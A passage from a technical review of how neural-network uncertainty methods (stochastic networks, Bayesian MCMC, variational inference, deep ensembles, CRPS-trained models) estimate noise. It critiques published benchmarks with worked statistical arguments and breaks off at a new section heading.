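On the circle, the BNN failed to find a proper boundary and misclassified several points near the centre. The SNN found the circle, and its random errors fell mostly in the same ring as those in the data. On the cubic, the BNN, with its last million steps kept as samples, followed the main shape of the curve, but its 95% band did not match the noise band. The SNN matched both the shape and the noise band. On the tangent, the BNN's average was accurate except at the left end, but its band again did not match the noise. The SNN's band widened to the right, as the noise did.

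Archibald and colleagues also trained an SNN to estimate a parameter of a curve from noisy measurements, without a BNN for comparison. This time the SNN's bands were wider than the noise. They attribute the extra width to sampling the curve at a limited number of random locations.

### What the plots can support

All of these results are plotted curves that the reader compares by eye. The paper gives no coverage, score or ratio of predicted to true noise, so a band 20% too narrow could still look like a match.

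The larger problem is that the paper doesn't state the BNN's likelihood or say whether the band includes noise. It describes the curve as the average of "BNN output samples" and the band as the "95% confidence band of BNN output". If these outputs are the values of f(x; w) for different weights w, the band is a credible band that leaves out the noise. Adding noise from the likelihood might have been enough to make it match the cubic's noise band. On the tangent, even a correctly computed predictive band would have missed the noise pattern if the likelihood assumed constant noise.

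Archibald and colleagues attribute the SNN's advantage to avoiding high-dimensional Bayesian inference. But a fully connected network with three neurons in each of eight layers has only about 100 weights and biases, which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can easily handle. The paper reports no acceptance rate, comparison between chains or other evidence that the sampler had converged. Twenty million steps may or may not be enough, depending on how far each one moved. So the BNN's band could be wrong because the sampler failed, because the noise was missing, or for both reasons.

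The BNN's layers may also have been unsuited to the circle. In a plain network with two inputs and two neurons per layer, each layer can stretch, bend or flatten the plane but can't fold it. A straight line through the last layer's output then corresponds to a boundary in the input plane that never closes, so no such network can separate the inside of a circle from the outside. The SNN's layers add a correction to their input, and with h = 1 they can fold the plane. The paper doesn't say whether the BNN's layers also had this form. If they didn't, no single draw from the posterior could have produced the circle, however good the sampler was.

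The same test also penalizes networks that represent the noise in their outputs instead of their layers. A network that outputs the true probability of each class describes the noisy boundary completely. But the test assigns classes by comparing each output with 0.5, which would turn that network's gradual boundary into a sharp one.

The tangent test is less informative about the SNN than it appears. Noise added near the input is multiplied by the slope of the curve, which is 1.3 at x = 0 and about 18 at x = 1. The σ_n start at 0.01, and first-layer noise of that size would become output noise of about 0.013 at x = 0 and 0.18 at x = 1. The band could therefore widen to the right even if training never changed the σ_n.

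### The best network under this loss has no noise

Let d be the difference between the network's average output and the observed outcome, and let η be the network's own noise, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The noise in the network is independent of the noise in the data, because the computer draws it separately. For a convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality states that

E[ℓ(d + η)] ≥ ℓ(d)

where the average is over η. This holds for every outcome in the data, so removing the network's noise and keeping its average output never makes the loss worse. For squared error, the average of (d + η)² is d² + s². If the data have noise of 0.2 and the average output is exactly right, a network with matching noise has an expected loss of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, while a network with no noise has a loss of 0.04.

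The same effect occurs in single-path training. With one layer, no drift and squared error, the output is x + σω, so Y = 2(x + σω − y) and Z = Yω. The average of Z is 2σ however noisy the data are, so each training step shrinks σ on average.

A network with random outputs can't have a lower expected loss than the best deterministic network under any loss, convex or not, that compares one draw from the network with one observed outcome. Let c(x) be the average loss of an output x over all the outcomes at some input. The random network's expected loss at that input is the average of c over its outputs, which is at least the smallest value of c, the expected loss of a network that always gives the best output.

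The 2020 paper writes its loss as ‖X_T − Γ‖, where X_T is the output and Γ the training outcome, but doesn't specify the norm. Every norm is convex, so the argument covers the objective as written. Archibald, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Analysis for Training Stochastic Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the same form and add an optional running cost. That cost could in principle favor noise, but they don't specify one that does. They prove that training converges, but the minimum it would converge to has no noise.

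The 2022 paper nevertheless shows another close match. An SNN with eight layers of four neurons learned sin(2πx) from 10,000 observations with noise of 0.05. After eight million steps, its plotted band was very close to the true band. The same network failed when ReLU, an activation function with no upper bound, replaced the sigmoid. A larger SNN, with 15 layers of 40 neurons, also matched the noise band of a function with eight inputs.

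The stated loss does not explain these matches. In the 2020 cubic test, eight layers with noise of 0.01 each produce output noise of only about 0.028 if nothing amplifies it, a seventh of the true 0.2. Something must have increased the noise, although the loss favours reducing it. Later layers may have amplified it, the one-layer shift in the slopes may have distorted the gradient, or the code may have used a different loss. A very small network might also benefit from some noise because it smooths the average output, but that would not explain why the noise matches the data's. To test whether the SNN's band tracks the data's noise, one could double that noise, keep the average curve the same, and check whether the band doubles too.

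*A High-order Backpropagation Algorithm for Neural Stochastic Differential Equation Model* (Sheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more accurate backward pass but keeps the unspecified norm. Its theory also assumes that the noise stays above a positive minimum. This rules out a network with no noise, but if less noise lowers the loss, training would then push σ towards that minimum, which is unrelated to the data.

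### The Stochastic Operator Network

*Stochastic Operator Network* (Bausback, Tang and colleagues, 2025) states its training loss and reports numerical estimates of the noise. An operator network takes a whole function and returns another function, such as its integral. The standard design, DeepONet, has one part that reads the input function at fixed points and another that reads the location where the user wants the answer. The Stochastic Operator Network (SON) replaces the part that reads the function with an SNN and is trained with mean squared error.

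To measure the learned noise, Bausback and colleagues ran the trained network repeatedly on each test example, took the standard deviation of the outputs, and averaged it over all the examples:

| Test | True noise | Recovered noise |
|---|---|---|
| Running integral (three trainings) | 0.1 | 0.143, 0.164, 0.135 |
| Single differential equation (three trainings) | 0.1 | 0.093, 0.072, 0.099 |
| Two linked differential equations (one value per output) | 0.1 | 0.069, 0.17 |
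| Double integral | 0.05 | 0.036 |

The SON's noise estimates have the right order of magnitude, but they were 35% to 64% too large in the first test and up to 28% too small in the second. Bausback and colleagues conclude that the SON consistently recovers the noise level, but the average recovered noise differed by a factor of 1.7 between the two tests, which had the same true noise and initial set-up. The averages can also hide errors that cancel between inputs.

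The reported losses are consistent with the argument that squared error is lowest when the network adds no noise. In the second test, the final mean squared error was about 0.0178. The noise in the data contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and the network's own noise contributes about 0.008, averaged over the three trainings, so together they account for the whole loss. Without its noise, the same network would have scored about 0.01. Training therefore ended well short of the minimum, and the recovered noise was what remained in the network when training stopped.

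An ordinary DeepONet, which adds no noise, reached a lower training loss than the SON in both tests where the paper compares them. The losses were 0.016 and about 0.04 respectively on the running integral, and 0.002 and about 0.03 on the double integral. The paper describes the SON's errors as within the level of the noise, but this compares a squared error with a standard deviation. On the double integral, the square root of the SON's loss is about 0.17, more than three times the noise's standard deviation of 0.05. Even after subtracting the noise in the data and in the network, the SON's average prediction on that test was typically off by about 0.16.

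In the double integral test, Bausback and colleagues added dropout to the layers that set the noise size. They say this helped prevent the predicted noise from "exploding" after many rounds of training. Larger noise doesn't reduce squared error, so this growth suggests that the rough gradients didn't always follow the loss. The recovered noise level may therefore depend as much on the starting values, learning rate and stopping time as on the data.

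### Taking the noise size from the residuals

A later paper by several of the same researchers deals with the problem by no longer learning the size of the noise through training. In *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange*, Tang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write that this kind of training "does not directly determine the overall magnitude of the stochastic fluctuations". They train an ordinary network on squared error and freeze it. The standard deviation of its residuals sets the size of the noise, and a second network learns only how the noise varies over space and time. In two of the experiments, they also rescale the second network's output at every step, and for one of these they explain that the rescaling stops the noise from shrinking during training.

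In this line of work, this comes closest to answering the objection, though it changes the method instead of defending the original loss. The residuals still include the network's own error, as they do in a mean-variance network with a warm-up. In a test on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the test data came from five groups of initial conditions. In the worst group, the network's error made up 80% of the mean squared residual (0.0072 out of 0.0089), so a noise level set from those residuals would be more than twice the true one.

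If the second phase uses squared error, it may not learn the pattern of the noise either. The network's noise adds its total variance over all locations to the loss. The rescaling holds that total fixed, so the loss doesn't depend on how the noise is distributed across locations. In the plots, the bands are close to the true noise for Burgers' equation and agree reasonably well with it for a two-dimensional flow. But the residuals had already set the bands' overall width, so the plots can't show how much the second phase contributed.

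### Comparing two draws

A loss can reward the right amount of noise if it compares the network's draws with each other as well as with the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this in the two-sample form given earlier:

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second rewards distance between two independent draws, X and X′.

To find the best noise level, suppose that the average output is correct and that both the data and the network have normal noise, with standard deviations σ and s. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation a has an average absolute value of a√(2/π). The difference between the network's output and the outcome has variance σ² + s², and the difference between two draws has variance 2s². The expected score is therefore

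√(2/π) [√(σ² + s²) − s/√2]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s/√(σ² + s²) = 1/√2. Squaring both sides gives 2s² = σ² + s², so s = σ. For data with noise of 0.2, the three losses are:

| Network noise | Squared error | Absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.226 | 0.113 |
| 0.3 | 0.130 | 0.288 | 0.118 |
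| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.357 | 0.131 |

Only the CRPS is lowest at 0.2. The same result holds for noise of any shape, because the true distribution always has the best expected CRPS. The result depends on the CRPS using absolute values. If it used squares, the expected score would be σ² + s² − s² = σ², which is the same for every level of network noise.

In training, two draws per example are enough to estimate the score:

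½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

This is zero if the outcome lies between the draws, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer draw. Spreading the draws apart makes them more likely to land on opposite sides of the outcome. But the draws are independent, so about half the time both land on the same side, and a larger spread then puts them further from the outcome. The two effects balance at the true noise level.

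In the formula for more than two draws, the average distance between draws should include only pairs of different draws. Some versions also count each draw's distance from itself, which is always zero, and this makes the reward for spread too small. With normal noise, training on such a version would lead to a noise level 38% of the true one with two draws and 82% with ten.

The CRPS suits SNNs because it can be computed from the network's draws alone. When noise passes through several nonlinear layers, the likelihood of an outcome usually has no simple formula, so the Gaussian loss of a mean-variance network can't be used. But like the quantile loss, the CRPS doesn't prevent overfitting, because a flexible enough network can score zero by making both draws for each training input equal the observed outcome.

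### Models trained on the CRPS

Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced engression in 2023. The network receives random numbers along with the inputs and trains on the energy score. This score extends the CRPS to outcomes with several components by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors. They mainly wanted to predict beyond the range of the training data. If noise enters before a nonlinear function, as in y = g(x + η), the scatter near the edge of that range reveals something about g just outside the range.

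Weather forecasting uses the same approach on a much larger scale. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained AIFS-CRPS on a version of the score that almost fully corrects for the number of draws. Google DeepMind's Functional Generative Network (FGN), from 2025, draws 32 random numbers for each step of the forecast and uses them to adjust the calculations in every layer. FGN is trained on a score computed separately for each location, but the same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, so the forecasts for neighbouring places still vary together. FGN also combines four separately trained networks to represent model uncertainty. It achieved a better CRPS than GenCast, the company's earlier ensemble model.

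A more accurate average can improve the CRPS even if the spread is no better, so weather forecasters separately compare the spread of an ensemble with the error of its average. If the outcome and the M draws in the ensemble all come from the same distribution, the expected squared error of the ensemble's average is (1 + 1/M) times the variance of the draws. This check averages over many forecasts. Forecasters observe only one outcome for each starting state, so nobody knows the true noise at any particular input.

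Simulated physics allows a more direct check. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) compares several operator networks on two equations with random terms. Each model trained on 10,000 examples, and the test set had 64 outcomes for each of 32 inputs. An ordinary Fourier neural operator, another standard design, had the lowest error in the average but failed to capture the variability of the outcomes. The probabilistic neural operator, which trains on the energy score, matched the overall distribution better. The paper's new model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, came closest on both equations, as measured by the energy distance between predicted and true outcomes.

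## Which methods recover the noise when the truth is known?

At Sandia National Laboratories, Ries and colleagues compared MCMC with other training methods on data whose noise they had set themselves. They drew outcomes from the curve

0.5x − 8x² − x³ + 2x⁴

and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true 90% noise band is therefore ±1.645, or 3.29 wide, at every input. They left a block of inputs out of the training data to see how each method behaved in the gap.

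They simulated 100 datasets and trained networks on them using MCMC, variational inference, the bootstrap and deep ensembles. The networks had one hidden layer of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 nodes, and each ensemble or bootstrap contained 100 networks. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and an "oracle", a least-squares fit that was given the form of the curve and only had to estimate its coefficients.

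The oracle's 90% intervals covered about 90% of outcomes, both near the training data and in the gap. Near the training data, the MCMC intervals were about as wide as the oracle's and covered more than 90%. Most of the width there comes from the noise, so MCMC must have estimated the noise level fairly well. The test suited MCMC because its likelihood correctly assumed normal noise with constant variance, and the sampler learned that variance along with the weights.

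Some of the over-coverage near the training data arises because the check used the same outcomes that the networks had trained on. In a linear regression with a tenth as many coefficients as examples, the squared training residuals average 0.9σ², while the correct variance for new observations averages 1.1σ². A correct 90% predictive band therefore contains about 93% of the training outcomes.

In the gap, the width of the MCMC band depended heavily on network size. With 40 nodes, the band averaged 27.4 wide, more than eight times the width of the noise band. For a normal predictive distribution, this means a standard deviation of 8.3 and a variance of 69, of which the noise contributes 1. A band should be wide where there are no data, but this one was wider than necessary, since networks with 10 or more nodes covered more than 90% of the outcomes in the gap. The prior may be partly responsible.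 If every output weight has the same prior variance, the prior variance of the output is proportional to the number of nodes, so a network with 40 nodes has twice the prior standard deviation of one with 10. Training data reduce this spread nearby but have little effect in the gap.

Variational inference did much worse than MCMC. Its band was about as wide inside the data gap as outside it, which suggests that its uncertainty estimate didn't reflect the missing data. It also failed to converge with 40 nodes. Ries and colleagues think other software or another variational algorithm might have done better.

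### Intervals without a noise term

The deep ensembles and the bootstrap had extremely low coverage both near the training data and in the gap, probably because their intervals left out the noise. Ries and colleagues describe a noise variance for the Bayesian networks but not for the ensembles or the bootstrap, whose intervals come from the spread of the networks' predictions.

Like a credible band, such an interval misses most new observations even if it is correct for the average. For example, with five coefficients, 100 training points and noise of 1, a correct 90% interval for the average would contain only 29% of new observations.

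Ries and colleagues instead attribute the ensembles' failure to their members differing only in their starting weights. This doesn't explain the bootstrap's poor regression results, which they call surprising, because the bootstrap resamples the data. A missing noise term would explain both failures. It would also explain why the bootstrap did well in their classification test, where the intervals were for a class probability and needed no noise term.

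The ensemble and bootstrap methods predicted the mean less accurately than MCMC, and their bands hardly widened in the gap. Adding a noise term would probably have brought their coverage near the training data close to 90%, but it would not have fixed either problem. The Sandia results are therefore good evidence that these methods underestimated model uncertainty in the gap, but they don't show that ensembles estimate noise badly. The study did not test the original deep ensembles, whose members are mean-variance networks.

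### Class probabilities

For classification, Ries and colleagues generated two classes of data from two overlapping normal distributions and then distorted the data. They knew the true probability of each class at every input, so they could count how often a 90% interval contained it. The networks had three layers.

MCMC covered about 90% of the true probabilities once the layers had more than two nodes. The bootstrap reached 90% with five nodes per layer but fell below that with more. The Gaussian process covered about 75%, and the deep ensembles and variational inference covered far too few. Leaving out the noise could explain the ensembles' failure in regression, but it can't explain their failure here. High coverage alone doesn't make an interval useful, because an interval from 0 to 1 would contain every probability. The MCMC intervals widened as the networks grew, until they were too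 wide to be useful.

Ries and colleagues also checked the calibration of the class probabilities, which represent the noise in classification. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. MCMC, the deep ensembles and the Gaussian process had similar errors. The bootstrap with five nodes per layer had the lowest error, and variational inference had the highest. MCMC gave much better intervals around the class probabilities than the ensembles did, so it was better at estimating model uncertainty on this dataset. But its class probabilities were only about as well calibrated as theirs, so it had no advantage in estimating the noise.

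Earlier work by Benjamin Kompa, Jasper Snoek and Andrew Beam found a similar pattern in regression. As Ries and colleagues summarize it, dropout and ensembles had low coverage that varied widely between runs, while Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes had the expected coverage and varied little. In classification, every method had adequate coverage on data like the training data, but generally poor coverage when the data shifted. The regression results support the ranking of the methods for regression intervals. But coverage alone can't show whether a method with low coverage estimated the noise wrongly or never included it.

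### MCMC against variational inference

If all the methods have the same likelihood and include the noise, the differences between them are much smaller. Hosseini and Karimi (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Nonlinear Regression*, compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) and variational inference on the same network. The data had five inputs between −2 and 2, and the outcome was

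y = sin(x₁) + 0.5x₂² − 0.3x₃x₄ + exp(−x₅²) + ε

with constant noise of 0.1. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units, which makes 561 weights and biases, and trained on 1,000 examples. They repeated the experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

The true 95% noise band is 0.392 wide. The last column below gives the width that a 95% band would need if the errors were normal and equally large at every input, which is 3.92 times the square root of the mean squared error:

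| Method | Coverage of 95% band | Mean squared error | Mean width | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94% | 0.0124 | 0.482 | 0.437 |
| NUTS | 95% | 0.0118 | 0.497 | 0.426 |
| Variational inference | 93% | 0.0131 | 0.452 | 0.449 |

Hosseini and Karimi conclude that the two samplers, HMC and NUTS, are better calibrated than variational inference, which is slightly overconfident. Coverage at other levels also supports this. For 80% bands, HMC covered 81%, NUTS 80% and variational inference 78%. Variational inference was several times faster.

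The NUTS bands covered 95% of outcomes, but bands of that width would cover about 98% if the errors were equally large everywhere. The bands must therefore have been too narrow at some inputs, or in some of the 50 repetitions, and too wide in others, like the constant band in the two-halves example. The same applies to HMC and, to a lesser extent, to variational inference.

The experiment also may not have tested noise estimation. The model that Hosseini and Karimi describe has a prior on the weights but none on the noise variance, and their posterior covers only the weights. If they gave all three methods the correct noise level, the experiment compared only the model uncertainty that each method added to it. This would explain why the results were so close, because noise makes up most of the variance in every band.

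A second experiment used only 50 observations and heavy-tailed noise, which produced occasional outliers. The bands from HMC and variational inference both covered 92% and were almost equally wide. However, the model was a sine curve with three unknown coefficients instead of a neural network. Independent normal distributions are more likely to be a good approximation for three coefficients than for hundreds of weights.

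The third experiment did require the networks to learn the noise. The average outcome was sin(x), and the noise was

σ(x) = 0.10 + 0.15|x|

for x between −3 and 3, so it rose from 0.10 in the middle to 0.55 at the edges. Hosseini and Karimi trained a mean-variance network in the ordinary way and by variational inference, but not by MCMC. The noise averages 0.325 over this range, so the true 95% noise band has an average width of 1.27. The ordinary network's band had an average width of 1.334 and covered 95% of outcomes. The Bayesian network's band had an average width of 1.338 and covered 97%. Both were about 5% wider than the true band, and the ordinary network had the more accurate mean.

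The article reports that the Bayesian network's coverage was closer to 95%, but its table of results shows the opposite. It also describes the Bayesian band as following the changing noise more flexibly. The averages can't show whether it does, because a band with a constant width of 1.334 would cover about 93% of outcomes while ignoring a more than fivefold rise in the noise. Comparing the predicted σ(x) with the true one at each input would have answered the question directly.

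### Noise measured by repeated simulation

Yi and Bessa did compare predicted noise with known noise. The first two steps of their method train the separate mean and variance networks described in the earlier section. The third trains a Bayesian network for the mean, starting from the mean network's weights and holding the estimated variance fixed. This gives a more accurate mean, and the variance network can be retrained on the new residuals. The results settled after one such repetition on every dataset they tried.

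The Bayesian step worked best with a version of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics that adapts the step size to each weight. It was compared with joint training, in which one network learns both the mean and the variance, by either ordinary optimization or a Bayesian method.

The main test used the composite material whose stress varies with the random arrangement of its particles. The networks received a sequence of 100 deformations and predicted the stress at each step. Yi and Bessa trained them on 50 to 1,000 sequences, repeated each training run five times, and tested on 100 further sequences.

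Langevin sampling with a separate variance network did best overall. Its mean was about as accurate as that of a network trained only to predict the mean, and its bands for the average had better coverage and became narrower as the data grew. The jointly trained Bayesian networks overestimated the noise and had less accurate means. Their coverage and likelihood became comparable only with more than 600 training sequences. Jointly trained ensembles predicted much worse than the three-step method with 50 sequences, but did well with 800.

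The results for the noise estimates themselves are less favourable to Bayesian training. By Wasserstein distance, the three-step method was only about as good as the best ordinary mean-variance network, which was trained with the β-NLL loss at β = 0.5. The three-step method also gets its noise estimate from an ordinary network, so Langevin sampling can improve that estimate only indirectly, by supplying more accurate residuals. The test shows that estimating the noise separately from the Bayesian step works better than learning everything together, and that sampling then adds a useful estimate of model uncertainty.

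The loss for the variance network mattered a great deal. Yi and Bessa kept the rest of their method the same and compared three losses. The first was the gamma likelihood for squared residuals, the second was β-NLL, and the third was the usual Gaussian likelihood with the outputs μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), which they call natural. These are the average Wasserstein distances to the true distribution, where lower is better:

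| Training sequences | Gamma | β-NLL | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0210 | 0.0426 | 0.0361 |
| 100 | 0.0167 | 0.0317 | 0.0279 |
| 400 | 0.0094 | 0.0173 | 0.0143 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0104 | 0.0099 |

Part of these differences may come from errors in estimating the mean instead of the noise. With 50 sequences, for example, the relative error of the mean was 24.7% with β-NLL and 15.1% with the gamma loss. The natural version is a fairer comparison because its error in the mean was 16.3%, nearly the same as with the gamma loss. Its distance was still 72% larger than with the gamma loss, so most of that difference must come from the noise estimate.

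Increasing the data from 50 to 1,000 sequences reduced the distance by about two thirds with the gamma loss and by about three quarters with the other losses. Yi and Bessa describe the noise estimate as stable beyond 400 sequences, but in this comparison the distance still fell by 29% between 400 and 1,000.

They also checked the Bayesian band for the average outcome against the true average, which they knew from repeated simulations. They compared stated and actual coverage at ten levels. With 50 sequences, the average gap was 14 percentage points for the three-step method and 18 for joint Langevin training. With 1,000 sequences, the gaps were 2.0 and 2.2 points, so the training method made little difference to this measure.

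### Faces, small datasets and shifted images

The face photographs were a harder test. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of age guesses was 13.5 years for the three-step method, 18.6 for the β-NLL network and 20.4 for joint Langevin training. The predicted means had root-mean-square errors of about 18 years for all three. If those errors were normally distributed, their average absolute size would be about 14 years, enough to explain the three-step method's entire distance. The other two methods had larger distances despite similar errors in the mean, which suggests that their noise estimates were worse. But the three-step method's 95% band for the average guess contained the true average for only 55% of the faces.

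On the one-dimensional function x sin x with growing noise, joint training overestimated the noise where x was above about 8 with every Bayesian method Yi and Bessa used. They then changed the noise to a constant 0.5 and trained on 5 to 200 points. With fewer than 30 points, joint Langevin training produced very large uncertainties because the network modeled much of its error in fitting the curve as noise. Ordinary mean-variance networks have the same problem.

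Variational inference was especially sensitive to joint training of the mean and variance. On the concrete-strength data, a variational network's average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −140.6 with joint training and −3.1 with the three-step method. On the yacht data, the scores were −174.5 and −1.8. The true noise in these datasets is unknown, so the scores don't measure how accurate the noise estimates were, but the jointly trained networks scored so much lower that they had clearly failed to train properly.

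Langevin sampling was much less sensitive. Joint training sometimes did better than the three-step method. On the yacht data, joint training had a log-likelihood of −1.00, compared with −1.27 for the three-step method, although its error in the mean was twice as large. The joint network had wider intervals, which Yi and Bessa interpret as overestimated noise.

Overestimating the noise can even improve a method's score when the test data differ from the training data. In a task of predicting a chair's angle from an image, joint Langevin training had a log-likelihood of −2.84 on ordinary test images, far worse than the three-step method's −0.14. On images with angles beyond the training range, the joint network scored −4.69 and the three-step method −46.56. The joint network's band was too wide for the ordinary images, but its width reduced the penalty when predictions were far off. A good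 score on shifted data therefore doesn't show that a method has estimated the noise well.

Yi and Bessa also found that their own method's estimates of noise and model uncertainty both increased on shifted images. If the noise stays the same, only the model uncertainty should increase. They attribute part of the rise to inflated noise estimates. The variance network has no training examples in the new region, so it has to extrapolate there.

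### Noise added to the inputs

Inputs can also contain measurement errors. The slope of the curve multiplies these errors, just as it multiplies noise added in a network's first layer. The noise in the output can therefore vary with the input even if the measuring instrument is equally accurate everywhere.

*DeepUQ* (Nevin et al., 2024) compared deep ensembles with evidential regression on simple numerical data and images, with noise added at three known levels to either the inputs or the outputs. In every experiment, both methods predicted more noise when the true noise was higher. But the amount they predicted was miscalibrated in half of the experiments with deep ensembles and in almost all of those with evidential regression. Both methods did worst on images with noisy inputs and at the highest noise level.

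How closely a noise estimate matches the true noise in a plot can also depend on the choice of test. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that predicts an outcome's magnitude R and direction d separately. The true direction always has length 1. When the same input has outcomes in different directions, the predicted direction averages them and becomes shorter, and the method turns this shortfall into a noise estimate. In a test on y = x³ with noise that rose from 0 at x = −2 to 20 at x = 2, the estimate closely followed the true noise in the paper's plot.

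For a single-number outcome, the method duplicates y to form the pair (y, y), which has only two possible directions, one for positive outcomes and one for negative ones. The test data suit this method. Where x = 2, the average outcome is 8 and the noise is 20, so outcomes often change sign, and a perfectly trained network with squared losses would estimate the noise at about 20.1. If the average were 200 with the same noise, nearly every outcome would be positive, the direction would keep its full length, and the estimate would be close to zero.

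### When the true noise is zero

In some datasets, a computer program calculates the outcomes, so repeating the calculation with the same inputs gives the same answer. In the energy-efficiency data, for example, building simulation software produced the heating loads. The inputs are the design features that varied between the simulated buildings, so the true noise band has practically no width.

Hosseini and Karimi use this dataset as their real-world test and describe the data as observational. Over 30 random splits, the 95% bands covered 94% of the heating loads with HMC, 95% with NUTS and 92% with variational inference. Their average widths were 6.8, 7.0 and 6.1. The NUTS band is perfectly calibrated when judged by coverage, but all of its width comes from the network's failure to reproduce the simulation. The NUTS network had a root-mean-square error of 1.10, while one of the mean-variance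 networks with separate penalties described earlier reached 0.47 on the same benchmark. A more accurate network would need a much narrower band for the same buildings.

Interatomic potentials are models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Researchers train them on accurate but slow quantum-mechanical calculations. A mean-variance network trained on such data still estimates noise but, as with the particle-collision amplitudes, the estimate almost entirely reflects the network's own error.

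A small amount of noise may remain because of how these networks describe the atoms. Many receive a list of numbers summarizing each atom's surroundings up to a certain distance. Two arrangements that differ only beyond that distance have the same description but can have slightly different energies. For the network, this difference is noise, just as the difference between the two thermometers was when the instrument labels were missing.

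Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, compared five types of network on several datasets, tuning each type separately. A deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout estimated model uncertainty, a mean-variance network and a mixture density network output a variance that the paper describes as noise, and a Bayesian network provided both. Where training data were plentiful, the networks with a variance output predicted their own errors about as well as the ensemble-based methods. Where data were sparse, the variance networks tended to overestimate their errors, while the ensemble-based methods tended to underestimate them.

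Ensembles can underestimate the error because the members share some of their mistakes. Suppose that every member's prediction is off by the same amount b, plus an independent error with variance v. The spread between members reveals only v, while the squared error of the average of M members is

b² + v/M

If ten members share an error of b = 0.3 and have a variance of v = 0.01, their standard deviation is 0.1, but the typical error of their average is 0.30. Adding members reduces only the part of the error that comes from v. Shared errors are likely where training data are sparse, because all the members fill in the same gap with the same kind of network.

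Treating model error as noise also causes a problem when the system's size changes. Wimer and colleagues calculate the variance of the total energy by adding the variances for each atom, which is correct if the atoms' errors are independent. Going from 100 atoms to 400 similar ones then doubles the standard deviation. But a network is likely to make similar errors for atoms in similar surroundings. If all the errors were identical, the error in the total energy would quadruple.

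Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) compared deep ensembles with Bayesian networks in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, using 7,815 titanium dioxide structures and 7,165 small organic molecules. The networks had two hidden layers of 15 units. For titanium dioxide, the team also trained on a fifth of the training set to see how the methods performed with less data.

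The ensembles did better on most measures of accuracy and uncertainty. The main exceptions were calibration error and, for the organic molecules, energy accuracy, where the Bayesian networks were competitive or better. The ensemble's uncertainty was the standard deviation of its members' predictions, with no noise term. An interval without a noise term was bound to fail in the Sandia regression test, but calculated energies contain almost no noise.

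Neither benchmark tested MCMC. Farris and colleagues trained their Bayesian networks by variational inference, and Wimer and colleagues used Flipout layers, a variational technique that varies the random weights between examples. In the Sandia tests, variational inference did far worse than MCMC on the same kinds of network, so beating variational networks doesn't show that ensembles beat Bayesian networks in general.

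## Can an exactly computed posterior still give the wrong band?

An exactly computed posterior can still give the wrong band if the model misdescribes the noise, because even a perfect sampler reproduces that mistake. A Bayesian network's band can also be wrong because the sampler approximates the posterior poorly. Longer chains help only with this second problem.

Take the two-halves data again, with noise of 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.3 on the other half, and train a Bayesian network with a single noise level σ on them. Suppose the network has the average outcome right. The squared errors then average (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, so with n observations the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

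−(n/2) [log σ² + 0.05/σ²]

The posterior peaks at σ² = 0.05, or σ = 0.224. Its spread is about σ/√(2n), which is 0.016 with 100 observations and 0.0016 with 10,000. More data concentrate the posterior on a noise level that is wrong at every input, and a longer chain only estimates the same peak more precisely.

The resulting 95% noise band is ±0.438. In the quiet half it is more than twice as wide as it should be and contains practically every outcome. In the noisy half it is 25% too narrow and contains about 86% of outcomes. Overall coverage is 93%, which is too close to 95% to distinguish reliably with 200 test points. The credible band has the same fault. If separate weights fit the two halves, its width in the noisy half is based on noise of 0.224 instead of the true 0.3, so it contains the true average only about 86% of the time, however much data there is.

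An ordinary network with one noise level would also settle at 0.224, so the error comes from the likelihood, not from Bayesian training. A likelihood with the right noise in each half would raise the log-likelihood by an average of 0.255 per observation, which favours it by a factor of about 10¹¹ over 100 observations. Fitting both models makes the mistake easy to find, but running a sampler on the constant-noise model alone does not reveal it.

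A wrong noise level can also distort the average prediction. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) fits two Gaussian processes to the same points, one with a noise variance of 1 and the other with 0.01. With a variance of 1, the noise term absorbs much of the pattern and the curve misses many of the points. With 0.01, the curve runs through nearly all of them.

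Heavy-tailed noise is harder to spot. Suppose the noise follows a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. With plenty of data, a normal likelihood finds the right standard deviation but not the right shape:

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 61% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 97.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% |

The assumed normal noise and the true noise happen to give the same 95% band, so the most common check misses the error, although outcomes fall outside the 99.9% band about ten times as often as they should. The normal likelihood also gives outliers too much weight, so it needs about 43% more data to estimate the mean as precisely as the correct likelihood would. With two or fewer degrees of freedom, the noise has no finite variance, and the estimate of σ tends to keep rising as larger outliers arrive. A Student's t likelihood avoids these problems,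 and the sampler can draw its degrees of freedom along with the weights.

### The prior's part in the width

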